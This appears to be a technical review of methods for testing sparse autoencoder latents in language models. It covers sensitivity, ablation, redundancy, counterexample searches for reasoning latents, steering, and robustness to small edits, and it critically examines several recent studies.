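Tian and colleagues measure a latent's sensitivity, which is how often it fires on texts that resemble its activating examples. For each latent, they collect 15 short excerpts that activate it, ten with the highest activations and five drawn at random with a preference for stronger ones. GPT-4.1-mini writes ten new texts like these excerpts, and the latent's sensitivity is the share of the ten that activate it. The prompt leaves out the latent's label because, if the texts were based on it, a failure to fire might only mean that the label was wrong. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

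The method was first applied to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B. Most of the 2,061 latents tested had high sensitivity. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with the labelling score (0.24). Of the 1,347 latents with a labelling score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, but the 82 that fired on five or fewer of their ten texts are only 6% of the well-labeled group. Ten texts also give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If the texts were independent, a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would fire on five or fewer about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 may be more sensitive than they appear. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23 that fired on two or fewer, since a latent with a sensitivity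 of 0.7 would do so only about 0.2% of the time.

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable texts. To check this, human annotators compared 102 texts with activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 texts that had activated it. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated, and none of the 16 texts written for other latents as closely related or indistinguishable. One of the researchers helped with the annotation, but the blinding makes bias less likely. Annotators can also overlook a narrow condition that the latent depends on, such as a particular preceding word. The latent would then be reliable for a narrower concept than they had in mind.

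Tian and colleagues also checked whether the generated texts copied the activating examples. A generated text and an activating example shared a run of at least five tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for pairs of activating examples.

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider. Among 29 Gemma Scope SAEs, it was 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. It also fell with width in seven other SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to avoid absorption. At a fixed width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher average sensitivity.

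These averages leave out many latents. Tian and colleagues kept a latent only if it had at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens and if at least 90% of its excerpts still activated it after being trimmed to about 20 tokens. These filters removed 51% of latents from the narrower Gemma Scope SAEs and 79% from the widest, so the comparison covers a smaller and probably easier share of the wide dictionaries. The study did not test latents for very rare concepts or for concepts that take a long passage to establish.

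### The fixed budget of a TopK SAE

A TopK SAE can switch a latent off even when the latent's own score hasn't changed. Suppose a latent takes the last of the k places with a score of 1.02, just ahead of a competitor at 1.00. If a paraphrase raises the competitor's score to 1.05, the first latent's activation becomes zero. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, argue that this is why less common latents in TopK SAEs are unreliable.

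They define sensitivity as the chance that a latent active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. In their main experiments, they trained SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small and had GPT-4o write the paraphrases. They call a latent rare if it is active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of these latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while increasing the number of latents from 3,072 to 12,288 made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so a developer who looked only at reconstruction would choose the SAE with less sensitive rare latents.

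Latents probably drop out more often at larger k partly because a larger k lets in weaker activations, which are easier to lose. In a fixed dictionary, raising k from 32 to 128 can't switch off any latent on a given text, because the top 128 latents include the top 32. But Huang and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each k, so the latents themselves also differed.

To test whether closeness to the cut-off predicts dropouts, they sorted the selected latents by how far their scores were above it. After a paraphrase, 94% of latents in the eighth of cases nearest the cut-off lost their place, compared with 0.6% in the eighth farthest away. These figures seem to include latents that were never active. The 37,756 cases come to almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 text pairs, and at k = 128 some of the selected latents have negative scores, which ReLU sets to zero. When the cut-off is negative,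 a latent with a small positive score becomes inactive as soon as its score falls below zero, regardless of other latents' scores, so competition can't explain those dropouts.

Their repair, pairwise rank stabilization, adds a term to the training loss. For a text x and its paraphrase x′, the term is

λ × average of max(0, γ − (aᵢ(x′) − B(x′)))

The average covers the latents active on x. aᵢ(x′) is the score of latent i on the paraphrase, and B(x′) is a smooth average of the scores just below the cut-off, weighted toward the higher ones. With γ set to 0.01, a latent with a score of 1.00 against a B of 1.05 counts as 0.06 in the average, and a latent at least 0.01 above B counts as 0. Training therefore pushes latents that were active on the original text to score higher on the paraphrase than those just below the cut-off.

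The table gives the average sensitivity of rare latents. The held-out texts played no part in choosing the method or its settings.

| Model and test | Without the repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, texts used to choose settings | 0.585 | 0.707 |
| GPT-2 Small, held-out texts | 0.467 | 0.555 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.929 | 0.946 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.647 | 0.639 |

The held-out result is the best evidence that the repair works, though the repair had almost no effect on Gemma-2-9B. The first row is less certain because an appendix table gives a baseline of 0.454 for what appear to be the same SAEs, and the two baselines differ by more than the gain.

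On GPT-2 Small, the method raised reconstruction error by only about 1% and barely changed the share of latents that ever fire, though training also requires a set of paraphrases. A cruder method, which widened the gap at the cut-off for all texts, quadrupled the reconstruction error, reduced the share of latents that ever fire from 97% to 73%, and lowered the sensitivity of rare latents to 0.428.

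The repair may also reduce precision. Huang and colleagues report that the share of active latents that stayed on after a true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755. The gap between this share and the share for mismatched paraphrases hardly changed, going from 0.238 to 0.248, so the mismatched share must have risen too, from about 0.45 to 0.51. Most of the extra stability was therefore not specific to the text's meaning, and developers who use the repair should also measure false alarms.

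Huang and colleagues found that sensitivity falls as more latents are active, whereas Tian and colleagues found that it rises. The two studies measure different things. Huang and colleagues average the activation vectors of up to 64 tokens and run the SAE on the average, so a concept present on one of 64 tokens contributes a sixty-fourth of its strength. This probably makes more latents fall near the cut-off than in normal use, where the SAE processes each token separately. The latents they call rare are also common by the standard of Tian and colleagues, who include latents that fire about once in 130,000 tokens. Of roughly 11,900 latents that ever fired in the main GPT-2 SAE, about 8,800 were too rare for Huang and colleagues to test. Neither study gives a reason to choose a particular L0 for its effect on rare concepts.

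### Removing a latent from the model

To test whether the model needs a latent, researchers use ablation, which means removing the latent's contribution while the model runs:

h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ

Here h is the activation, zᵢ is the latent's activation and dᵢ is its decoder direction. Researchers then compare the output with and without the change. A latent is necessary for an output if removing it makes that output less likely. The result applies only to the texts and outputs tested. A latent for French words might be necessary for continuing a French sentence but not for answering a question about France.

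*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* ablates latents that respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangular". These latents are convenient to test because the correct label is clear and latents for the same word are easy to find in different SAEs. The study covers six models and three families of SAEs: Gemma Scope and a similar collection for GPT-2 Small; Llama Scope; and BatchTopK SAEs trained by independent developers.

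For the ablations, the researchers chose latents whose decoder direction closely matched one token's embedding, the vector that encodes the token when it enters the model. They removed each latent wherever it fired in 4,096 passages and measured the change in the token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. As controls, they removed random latents with similar average activations. They ran one test for each layer of seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of the 208 tests, removing the single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls.

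Many of the effects were tiny. For Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the median drop in the token's logit was 0.0024, which would lower the token's odds by about 0.24% if the other logits stayed the same. For Llama-3.1-8B, the median drop was 0.37, which would lower the odds by about 31%. Both count as significant, so the number of significant layers is a poor measure of how much the models depend on these latents.

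The effects also depended on depth. In Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Removing early latents disrupted later layers' computations more, while removing late latents changed the output more directly.

One weakness of the test is the output it measures. Measuring the logit of "contact" where the latent for that word fires shows only whether ablation makes the model less likely to repeat the word. The model may instead use the latent to predict "lenses", as in the earlier steering example, and the test would miss that effect. A small drop in the logit is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't need the latent.

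Geometry also contributes to the drop, because removing a direction that resembles a token's embedding can lower that token's logit whatever the latent's role. The researchers compared single-token latents with the other latents whose decoder directions were closest to the same embedding. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average drop was 1.91 for single-token latents and 1.32 for the comparison latents. The single-token latents still had significantly larger effects at eight of the nine layers tested.

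### Disagreement between SAE families

The result of an ablation can depend on which SAE supplies the latent. The study found 474 cases in Gemma-2-2B where a Gemma Scope SAE and a BatchTopK SAE both had a latent for the same token at the same layer. The researchers counted how many later layers each ablation disrupted, and treated the two SAEs as agreeing if the counts differed by at most two. The SAEs agreed in 93% of cases for code and mathematical terms, 48% for content words, and 29% for function words such as "the" and "of".

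The researchers suggest that function words are common enough for several latents to share them, so each SAE can divide the work differently. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing several latents at once. The 85 function-word cases also involve only 21 tokens. In the study's example, "al", ablation at layer 22 lowered the logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. But this "al" comes from "et al.", so it is an unusual function word. The Gemma Scope latent is labeled "the word et", so the two latents may not have had the same role.

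The rule for choosing active latents doesn't explain why removing latents does more damage in some SAE families than in others. Across 627 matched cases in two Gemma models, removing BatchTopK latents did more damage than removing Gemma Scope's JumpReLU latents. But among independently trained SAEs of equal width at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, removing JumpReLU latents did more damage than removing TopK ones. The researchers suspect that other aspects of training cause the differences, and they advise repeating ablations when switching to a different SAE family.

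### Reading a latent's role from the weights

The model's own weights can suggest which effects of a latent to measure. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examine what a latent reads and writes without running any text through the model. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculate an input score, which is the dot product of the latent's encoder direction and the token's embedding. A high input score means that the token tends to activate the latent. Their output score is the token's score under the logit lens. (Arad and colleagues use the same two names for different measures.)

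Liu and Deng also calculate how a latent affects the next attention layer. Each attention head forms a query at one position and compares it with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and the best matches receive the most attention. A latent's decoder direction can change the query, the key or both. It can therefore influence which positions the model takes information from without promoting any particular word.

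A latent counts as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. By output score, about a quarter of the latents in the two Gemma 2 models met all three criteria, with the highest share in early and late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share by output score rose from nearly zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last, while the share by input score started high and became negligible after the first third of the model. Early latents in this model mostly recognize tokens, and late ones mostly predict them. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to predict them, which may be why its two scores gave similar results.

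The overall shares depend heavily on the cut-offs. For the Gemma models, looser cut-offs raised the share to about 50% and stricter ones reduced it to 10%. The pattern across layers was much more stable. The spelling criterion also favours latents for single words, so a latent that fails it may still represent an abstract concept.

Liu and Deng checked their predictions by ablating each semantic latent on the text that activated it most and measuring the change in the logit of its highest-scoring output token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a non-semantic latent active at the same position. They matched the two latents by the length of their decoder directions but not by activation. The semantic latent was at its peak, while the other only had to be active, so ablating the semantic latent probably removed a larger contribution.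 The output token also came from the semantic latent's own list, so a large difference is unsurprising. A measure covering the whole vocabulary also showed a large difference, but the activations were unequal there too.

Removing latents whose weights suggested a strong role in a particular attention head changed the attention there far more than removing comparison latents did. In the Gemma models, non-semantic latents tended to have stronger links to attention than semantic ones. A latent whose top tokens look like nonsense may therefore still be useful, and an ablation test that measures a single word's logit could miss its effect. The method itself covers only the next attention layer and the direct path to the output, so it can't find a role that depends on the MLPs.

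### How redundancy can make a latent look unnecessary

Even with the right output, removing one latent at a time can give misleading results. Suppose two latents carry the same information, each with an activation of 1, and a later layer computes

output = min(1, z₁ + z₂)

Suppose a later layer outputs 1 when either of two latents is active and 0 when neither is. With both active, removing one leaves the output at 1, so each looks unnecessary. Removing both reduces it to 0. If the layer instead added two equal activations, removing one would halve the output, and ablation would detect the change. Redundancy is therefore hardest to detect when one source is enough, or when later layers make up for a loss.

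How an SAE is trained can also affect how widely it spreads information. In TopK SAEs on layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, the average logit drop from removing a single-token latent shrank from 0.152 at k = 25 to 0.036 at k = 100. This may be because a larger k lets more latents share the same word. JumpReLU SAEs showed no such trend across a similar range of L0.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* also claims, on weak evidence, that Llama Scope latents are redundant. The researchers applied the logit lens at the layer where they had removed the latent, and counted the token as recovered if its rank was within twice its original value. The token recovered for 96% to 98% of Llama Scope latents and 62% to 71% of Gemma Scope latents in the two Gemma 2 models. But later layers have not yet run at that point and cannot have compensated, so a small change in rank may only mean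 that the ablation had little immediate effect on the ranking. In the final output, removing latents from Llama-3.1-8B caused the largest median logit drop in the study. The researchers also used Llama Scope only on Llama models, so the SAE family may not explain the difference from Gemma Scope.

A better test removes latents in groups and compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. In the example with two latents, the separate effects add up to 0, but the joint effect is 1. Testing every pair is practical for 50 candidates, which form 1,225 pairs, but not for a whole dictionary. An analyst could start with latents that have similar decoder directions or fire on the same tokens. If removing the group has no effect, the concept may still be present in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, because ablation leaves that part in place.

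## Testing a label with counterexamples

Texts that fit a label usually contain both the concept and the words that go with it, so testing a latent on more of them can't show which of the two it detects. To find out whether a "reasoning" latent detects reasoning or the word "wait", an analyst needs texts that contain only one of them. Ma and colleagues built a procedure around such texts and applied it to candidate reasoning latents found with a contrast set. None of the latents they took through the whole procedure met their definition of a genuine reasoning latent.

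### What would count as a reasoning latent

The definition has three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity:** the latent fires reliably on reasoning text from diverse domains and much less on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it does not fire on text without reasoning that merely contains typical phrases, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- **Semantic invariance:** its activation stays about the same when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary, tone or style but keeps the logic.

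Reasoning here includes logical deduction, counterfactual reasoning and deliberative planning.

A high Cohen's d on one contrast set supports only part of the first criterion, because the texts may come from a narrow range of domains. Ma and colleagues used two collections of reasoning texts, one with worked solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics problems and the other with about 6,000 questions and answers on many subjects. They compared the top 100 latents from each collection at six layers of two Gemma 3 models and found that the two lists shared between 11 and 32 latents. This is more than the overlap of about one expected by chance, given 16,384 latents in each SAE, but most of the top candidates for mathematics were not top candidates for general questions. Some may have ranked just below the cut-off in the other collection. Even so, the small overlap is a reason to doubt that the lists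 consist of general reasoning latents, and this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what a text means.

### Why sparsity can favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about how an SAE could keep a lexical cue and lose the reasoning that accompanies it. They describe an activation on reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ stands for the cue, which always has strength a. The vector g stands for everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next. Its strength in each of n other directions is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n, so its average squared length is 1. All the directions are at right angles to one another, and the SAE already has one latent for each. The SAE's activations minimize the usual loss, with the penalty λ applied to their absolute values.

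Because of the right angles, each latent's activation can be worked out separately. The best choice is to move the true strength towards zero by λ/2, and to use zero if the strength was smaller than that. The cue keeps a strength of a − λ/2. The varied part has a typical strength of only b/√n in each direction, so for large n most of it falls below the threshold. On average, the squared length that the SAE keeps from the varied part is at most

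b² × 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

and φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u. The number u is the threshold divided by the typical strength in one direction.

Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.2. The cue keeps 90% of its strength however large n is. With 100 directions for the varied part, u is 1 and the bound is 0.48, so the SAE keeps at most 48% of that part's squared length. With 900 directions, u is 3 and the bound is about 0.003. The bound is loose, since an exact formula in the proof gives 0.15 and 0.0004. The varied part has the same total strength as the cue in this example, and the SAE loses most of it only because it is spread across so many directions.

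A second theorem covers TopK SAEs. On average, the K active latents keep at most a share K/n × (2 ln(2n) + 2) of the varied part. With K = 10 and n = 900, this upper bound is 19%, while the cue is almost certain to be among the ten strongest latents.

The setting is highly idealized. The dictionary is fixed and perfect, so there is no training, and its directions don't overlap, so there is no superposition. Activations can be negative, which the ReLU in an ordinary SAE prevents. The result depends most on the assumption that every piece of reasoning uses all n directions a little. Suppose each text instead used one direction at full strength, perhaps one for proof by contradiction and another for checking a sum. The SAE would then keep 90% of that strength, just as it does for the cue. A model might also have a single direction for reasoning in general, which an SAE could keep as easily as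 a cue. The theorem explains how an SAE can favor a cue over reasoning, but whether real models spread reasoning thinly has to be tested. Ma and colleagues call the analysis stylized and say it doesn't fully describe SAE training.

### Inserting a latent's strongest tokens

The experiments cover 22 configurations. The 14 main ones test seven combinations of model and layer, from two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, on each of two collections of reasoning texts. Six more use older Llama and Gemma models, and two repeat one main configuration with a different ranking of latents. The texts without reasoning come from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and papers.

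Ma and colleagues cut all texts to 64 tokens, which prevents differences in length from distorting the contrast set. But if they kept the first 64 tokens of each solution, as their description suggests, many of the reasoning texts would be openings in which the writer announces a plan. Using these texts in a contrast set would tend to select latents that respond to such announcements.

For each of the top 100 latents by Cohen's d, the researchers found the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts. They then inserted three of the latent's ten strongest tokens into each of 500 non-reasoning passages. In some versions they put the tokens at the start, and in others they scattered them through the passage or replaced random words with them. Further versions inserted phrases of two or three tokens. Of the eight versions, the one with the largest effect determined the latent's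 class. The last column of the table averages the results over the 14 main configurations.

| Class | Effect of the best insertion | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8, p below 0.01 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8, p below 0.01 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5, p below 0.05 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or p of 0.05 or more | 26% |

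The first three classes together made up 45% to 90% of latents in the main configurations, and 43% to 96% across all 22. These totals include weak effects. If activations follow a bell curve, a random passage with inserted tokens has a higher activation than a random one without them only 56% of the time at a d of 0.2, and 71% of the time at a d of 0.8. Only 1% to 8% of latents in the two Gemma 2 models were in the strongest class, so the evidence that a few tokens can drive latents is much weaker for these models than for Gemma 3.

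A large d also doesn't show that inserted tokens activate a latent as strongly as real reasoning does. Ma and colleagues compared the two for one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B with the mathematics texts. Inserting tokens raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, which is 94% of the way to the mean of 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, which is 36% of the way to the reasoning median of 144. Ma and colleagues emphasize the means, which a few very active latents or texts could dominate. Of the main configurations, this one had the fewest latents that responded to insertion, so the others may show a stronger effect.

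All eight versions use the latent's own strongest tokens, and the paper reports no comparison with arbitrary words. In that same configuration, putting the tokens at the start of the passage worked best for about 70% of latents. Any three out-of-place words there might change some activations. Inserting three neutral words of similar frequency would show how much of the effect is due to the disruption.

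Insertion also can't distinguish a latent that responds only to the cue from one that responds to both the cue and the concept. The table gives made-up activations for three latents on four kinds of text.

| Latent | Neither | Cue only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue latent | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Mixed latent | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Reasoning latent | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

An ordinary contrast set compares texts that mostly have both reasoning and the cue with texts that mostly have neither, so all three latents look equally good. Insertion compares the first two columns, and the reasoning latent passes this test while the cue latent and the mixed latent fail. Only the third column distinguishes the cue latent from the mixed one. Ma and colleagues paraphrased reasoning texts only for latents that had passed the insertion test, so they could have excluded a mixed latent before checking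 how it responds to reasoning without the cue. They concede that their results don't rule out mixed latents.

### Searching for counterexamples

A second test covered at most 20 context-dependent latents per configuration. For each latent, a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, tried to write texts that contradict the label. It received the latent's strongest tokens and some reasoning texts that activate the latent, with the activation at each token, and proposed a hypothesis about what the latent detects. It then wrote five texts that contain the proposed pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning texts that strongly activate the latent, trying to keep the reasoning but avoid the pattern.

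The researchers run these texts through the model under study and measure the latent's highest activation on each. If the latent's maximum on the original reasoning texts is M, a text without reasoning counts as a false positive when its highest activation exceeds 0.5M, and a paraphrase counts as a false negative when its highest activation stays below 0.05M. The search runs for up to ten rounds and stops early once it has found three false positives and three false negatives. Gemini then uses the evidence to classify the latent as a genuine reasoning latent or a confound.

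An earlier version of the preprint counted any reasoning text without the pattern as a possible false negative. Under that rule, a latent for arithmetic could have failed because it stayed inactive on a legal argument. It is fairer to test a latent on paraphrases of the texts that activate it most strongly.

In the main configurations, Gemini judged none of the 248 latents genuine and was highly confident about 236 of them. The other eight configurations added 126 verdicts, and none of those was "genuine" either.

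Latent 4010, from layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B, fired strongly on solutions to simple word problems. According to Gemini, it fired about equally strongly, at around 677, on a text that begins "First, I need to wipe the table" and mentions crumbs and paper towels. It did not fire on a paraphrase of one of the solutions, which starts with Olivia's 7 marbles, adds the 2 she finds and arrives at 9. Since the paraphrase contains the same arithmetic as the original, the latent misses some of the reasoning it had seemed to detect.

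Gemini labeled this latent a detector for the phrase "First, I need to", with the activation on "I". That label can't be quite right, because Gemma processes text from left to right and the activation at "I" doesn't depend on the words after it. The latent may instead respond to "First, I". An error like this in the label doesn't necessarily make the accompanying verdict wrong.

A latent in the context-dependent class may still respond to wording, but need a longer phrase or more of the right words than the insertion test supplies. The test inserts at most three tokens in a row, often in the middle of a passage. Latent 4010, a phrase detector, passed that test, but its counterexamples begin with the phrase. Three inserted words were also not enough for latent 444, which apparently responds to abstract nouns. Gemini's counterexample used "sentence", "structure", "topic", "paragraph" and "text"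 in one short passage about an editor.

### How much the verdicts can bear

The search measures activations but relies on Gemini to label whether a text contains reasoning, and some of Gemini's labels are doubtful. In one text labelled "non-reasoning", a speaker checks the recommended tyre pressure and works out which tyre is low. In another, someone hiding from guards plans a route through a ventilation shaft. Both involve planning, which the definition counts as reasoning, so the latents may have fired correctly.

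Some of the paraphrases have the opposite problem. For latent 491, Gemini turned a passage that works through the ethical concerns of AI into a plain statement that the risks are greatest during data collection. A latent for reasoning should arguably be inactive on such a statement. The marbles example and many others in the appendix don't have this weakness, but the paper doesn't report that anyone checked the texts without knowing the activations.

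Repeated search also makes rejection more likely, because the number of failures needed for rejection stays the same however many texts Gemini writes. Suppose a latent fires wrongly on 10% of the hostile texts and misses 10% of the paraphrases. Ten rounds produce 50 texts of each kind, and if the errors are independent, the chance of finding at least three errors of each kind is about 79%. With error rates of 5%, it is still about 21%. Many useful detectors would fail such a test.

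But most searches in the study ended too quickly for this to explain the result. The paper gives the number of rounds for only 153 of the 248 latents and doesn't explain why. For 47 of them, one round was enough, which means at least three of the first five texts of each kind were valid counterexamples. A latent with error rates of 10% would do that badly less than once in 10,000 tries. Another 68 needed two rounds. These latents fail often when someone is trying to make them fail, and how quickly they failed is stronger evidence of this than the fact that none passed. Three latents used all ten rounds and may have been closer to passing.

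The biggest gap is that Ma and colleagues report no positive control, meaning a latent known to represent its concept that is put through the same test. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the test found no reasoning latents because there were none or because almost no latent can pass it.

Good controls are hard to find. A latent for Arabic text, for example, might fire on Persian, which uses a similar script, and not on Arabic written in Latin letters. Three examples of each would be enough to reject it, even though it would be an excellent detector of Arabic script and a good detector of Arabic. A second control could be an ordinary probe, trained to distinguish reasoning texts in many styles from other texts, with the usual reasoning phrases equally common in both groups. The analyst would then run the same search for counterexamples on the probe. If it passed, the activations would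 contain a direction that meets the criteria but that the SAE latents missed. If it failed too, the test might be too strict, or the layer might not represent reasoning with one direction.

Reasoning may also be spread over many latents. One could respond to deduction and another to checking a sum, and neither would fire across all the domains that the first criterion requires. *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, by Chen, Plaat and van Stein, tested a set of latents together. Small Pythia models solved school mathematics problems, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. Copying a small set of latents from the first run into the second raised the log-probability of the answer. This is consistent with the finding that single latents fail, since a set can represent something that no single latent does. But the copied latents might partly represent the style of step-by-step text, so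 the same ambiguity about cues remains.

### Steering with reasoning latents

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with the three latents that ranked highest at layer 22 on the mathematics texts. They added each latent's decoder direction at twice the latent's maximum activation and tested the model on 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME) and on hard multiple-choice science questions (GPQA). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

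| Latent | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| 1053 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| 578 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

The paper describes these results as minimal changes or degradations, which understates the fall from 37.9% to 13.6%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should give about 25%. A score well below that suggests steering damaged the model's answers more generally, perhaps by preventing it from finishing them in a usable form. The experiment tested only three latents at one very high strength, so it can't show whether weaker steering would help.

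Better results from steering wouldn't prove much about representation either. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects latents that make keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely, then ranks them by how well they control the strategy. It reports that switching strategies this way can move a model from a wrong path to a correct one, raising accuracy by 7 percentage points. A latent could plausibly produce such a gain just by making a cue word more likely. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) in which replacing the token that ends a model's thinking with "wait" substantially improved its accuracy on competition mathematics. The word improves accuracy by making the model continue its ordinary computation.

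The same ambiguity affects *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2025), which finds reasoning latents through the vocabulary that reasoning models use. Its metric, ReasonScore, is used to select latents that are active at those words, on the hypothesis that the words mark moments of reasoning. Ma and colleagues tested the same SAE that Galichin and colleagues had used for DeepSeek's model, but chose latents with a contrast set, so their results don't directly apply to the latents that ReasonScore selects. Those latents need the same test even more, because they are selected using the cue words.

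### Detection without the cue words

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) applies similar tests to a different kind of SAE and gets a more encouraging result. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained an SAE on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and compared it with two SAEs that process tokens one at a time, all on the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B.

In each SAE, they looked for one latent for each of five kinds of reasoning: causal explanation, planning, backtracking, conditional assumption and induction. They chose each latent and its detection threshold in advance, then tested them on new passages, on passages rewritten to keep the reasoning but remove words such as "wait", and on passages rewritten to keep those words but remove the reasoning.

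The latent from the passage-level SAE detected 66% of the backtracking cases that had no cue words, while each token-level SAE detected under 5%. On the original passages, however, a token-level SAE had the highest detection rate. An analyst who tested only ordinary texts would have preferred an SAE that missed nearly all backtracking without cue words.

The low scores support the suspicion about token-level latents, while the 66% shows that a single latent can detect at least one kind of reasoning without the usual words. Such a latent would still probably fail the search by Ma and colleagues, which rejects a latent after a few failures, whereas the other study measures how often it succeeds. If the latent missed 34% of Gemini's paraphrases, and the misses were large enough to count as false negatives, the search would have about a 72% chance of finding three of them within two rounds.

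Passage-level averaging also makes part of the test easier to pass. As in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, averaging dilutes anything that occurs on a single token, so an isolated "wait" has little effect. Averaging preserves a style that runs through the whole passage. A passage-level latent could therefore respond little to isolated cue words and still respond to a general tone of planning and revision.

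Wang, Yang and colleagues also combine the two tests into one score by averaging the detection rate without cues and the rejection rate for cues alone. A latent that never fires would score 50%, with 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so the two rates are more informative when reported separately.

Other work points to the same weakness in token-level SAEs. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, examined which latents were most active on an outline for a blog post about car safety. In the token-level SAE, these latents represented only the outline's structure and particular words.

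### Adapting the test to another concept

The same approach works for concepts other than reasoning, but the analyst first has to decide what counts as the concept. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) selects latents that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and warns that a selected latent may instead track imperative phrasing, step-by-step structure or a formal tone. To test for imperative phrasing, an analyst could write four groups of prompts on matched topics, one for each column of the earlier table of made-up activations. One group would contain harmless instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to repotting a cactus", and another would contain harmful requests that aren't phrased as instructions, such as a chatty question about getting into a neighbour's bank account. People who don't know the activations should confirm which group each prompt belongs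 to, including borderline ones such as a question about how burglars choose houses.

The test has to measure a latent's activation where the analyst intends to use it. Ma and colleagues take the maximum over all tokens, so an inserted word can raise the score just because the latent fires on that word. The harm study measures its latents only at the marker that ends the user's turn, where an inserted word can affect the score only if the model carries information about it forward. The same latent could therefore fail one version of the test and pass the other.

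A language model can then search for new cues, as Gemini did, but the cues it finds are best treated as hypotheses. Once the search has suggested that the latent responds to formal tone, the analyst can write a fixed number of new prompts and report how many the latent misclassifies. If it fires on 5 of 50 harmless formal prompts, the estimated false-alarm rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. Using a fixed number of prompts removes the bias toward rejecting the label that an open-ended search creates. The analyst should repeat these steps on an ordinary probe for harm and on at least one latent with a simple, well-tested label, and should insert neutral words as well as suspected cues.

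When a label fails, the counterexamples can suggest a better one. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tests a label by generating texts that fit it and checking whether the latent fires. One latent was labeled "third-person singular verbs", but texts written to fit that label didn't activate it. It fired instead on the word "Hates" in film titles. Another latent had a label about web development. Texts on that topic didn't activate it, but texts about the Dart programming language activated it strongly. These tests show that the original labels were too broad, but they can't show that the new ones are broad enough. The "Hates" latent might also fire on "Loves" in film titles or "Hates" in song titles, so the narrower label needs to be tested with its own counterexamples.

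## Measuring how small changes of wording alter the active latents

A paraphrase that switches off a supposed reasoning latent casts doubt on that latent's label. Anyone who uses the whole list of active latents to describe a text also needs to know how much the list would change if one word changed. Li, Srinivas and colleagues developed a test for this in *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and later published a revised version of the paper as *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

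The test assumes that every text has a true list of concepts, each with a strength, and that this list doesn't depend on any model. An SAE is unreliable if two texts with similar concepts activate very different latents, or if two texts with unrelated concepts activate similar ones.

### Edit distance and concept overlap

Nobody can observe the true lists, so Li and colleagues use edit distance as a substitute for distance in meaning. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. If each word is one token, "The soup was hot" and "The soup was very hot" have an edit distance of 1.

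For the latents, they use the concept overlap ratio:

concept overlap ratio = (number of latents among the k most active in both texts) / k

Here k is the number of active latents in a reference text. If two texts each have 40 active latents and share 10, the ratio is 10/40, or 0.25.

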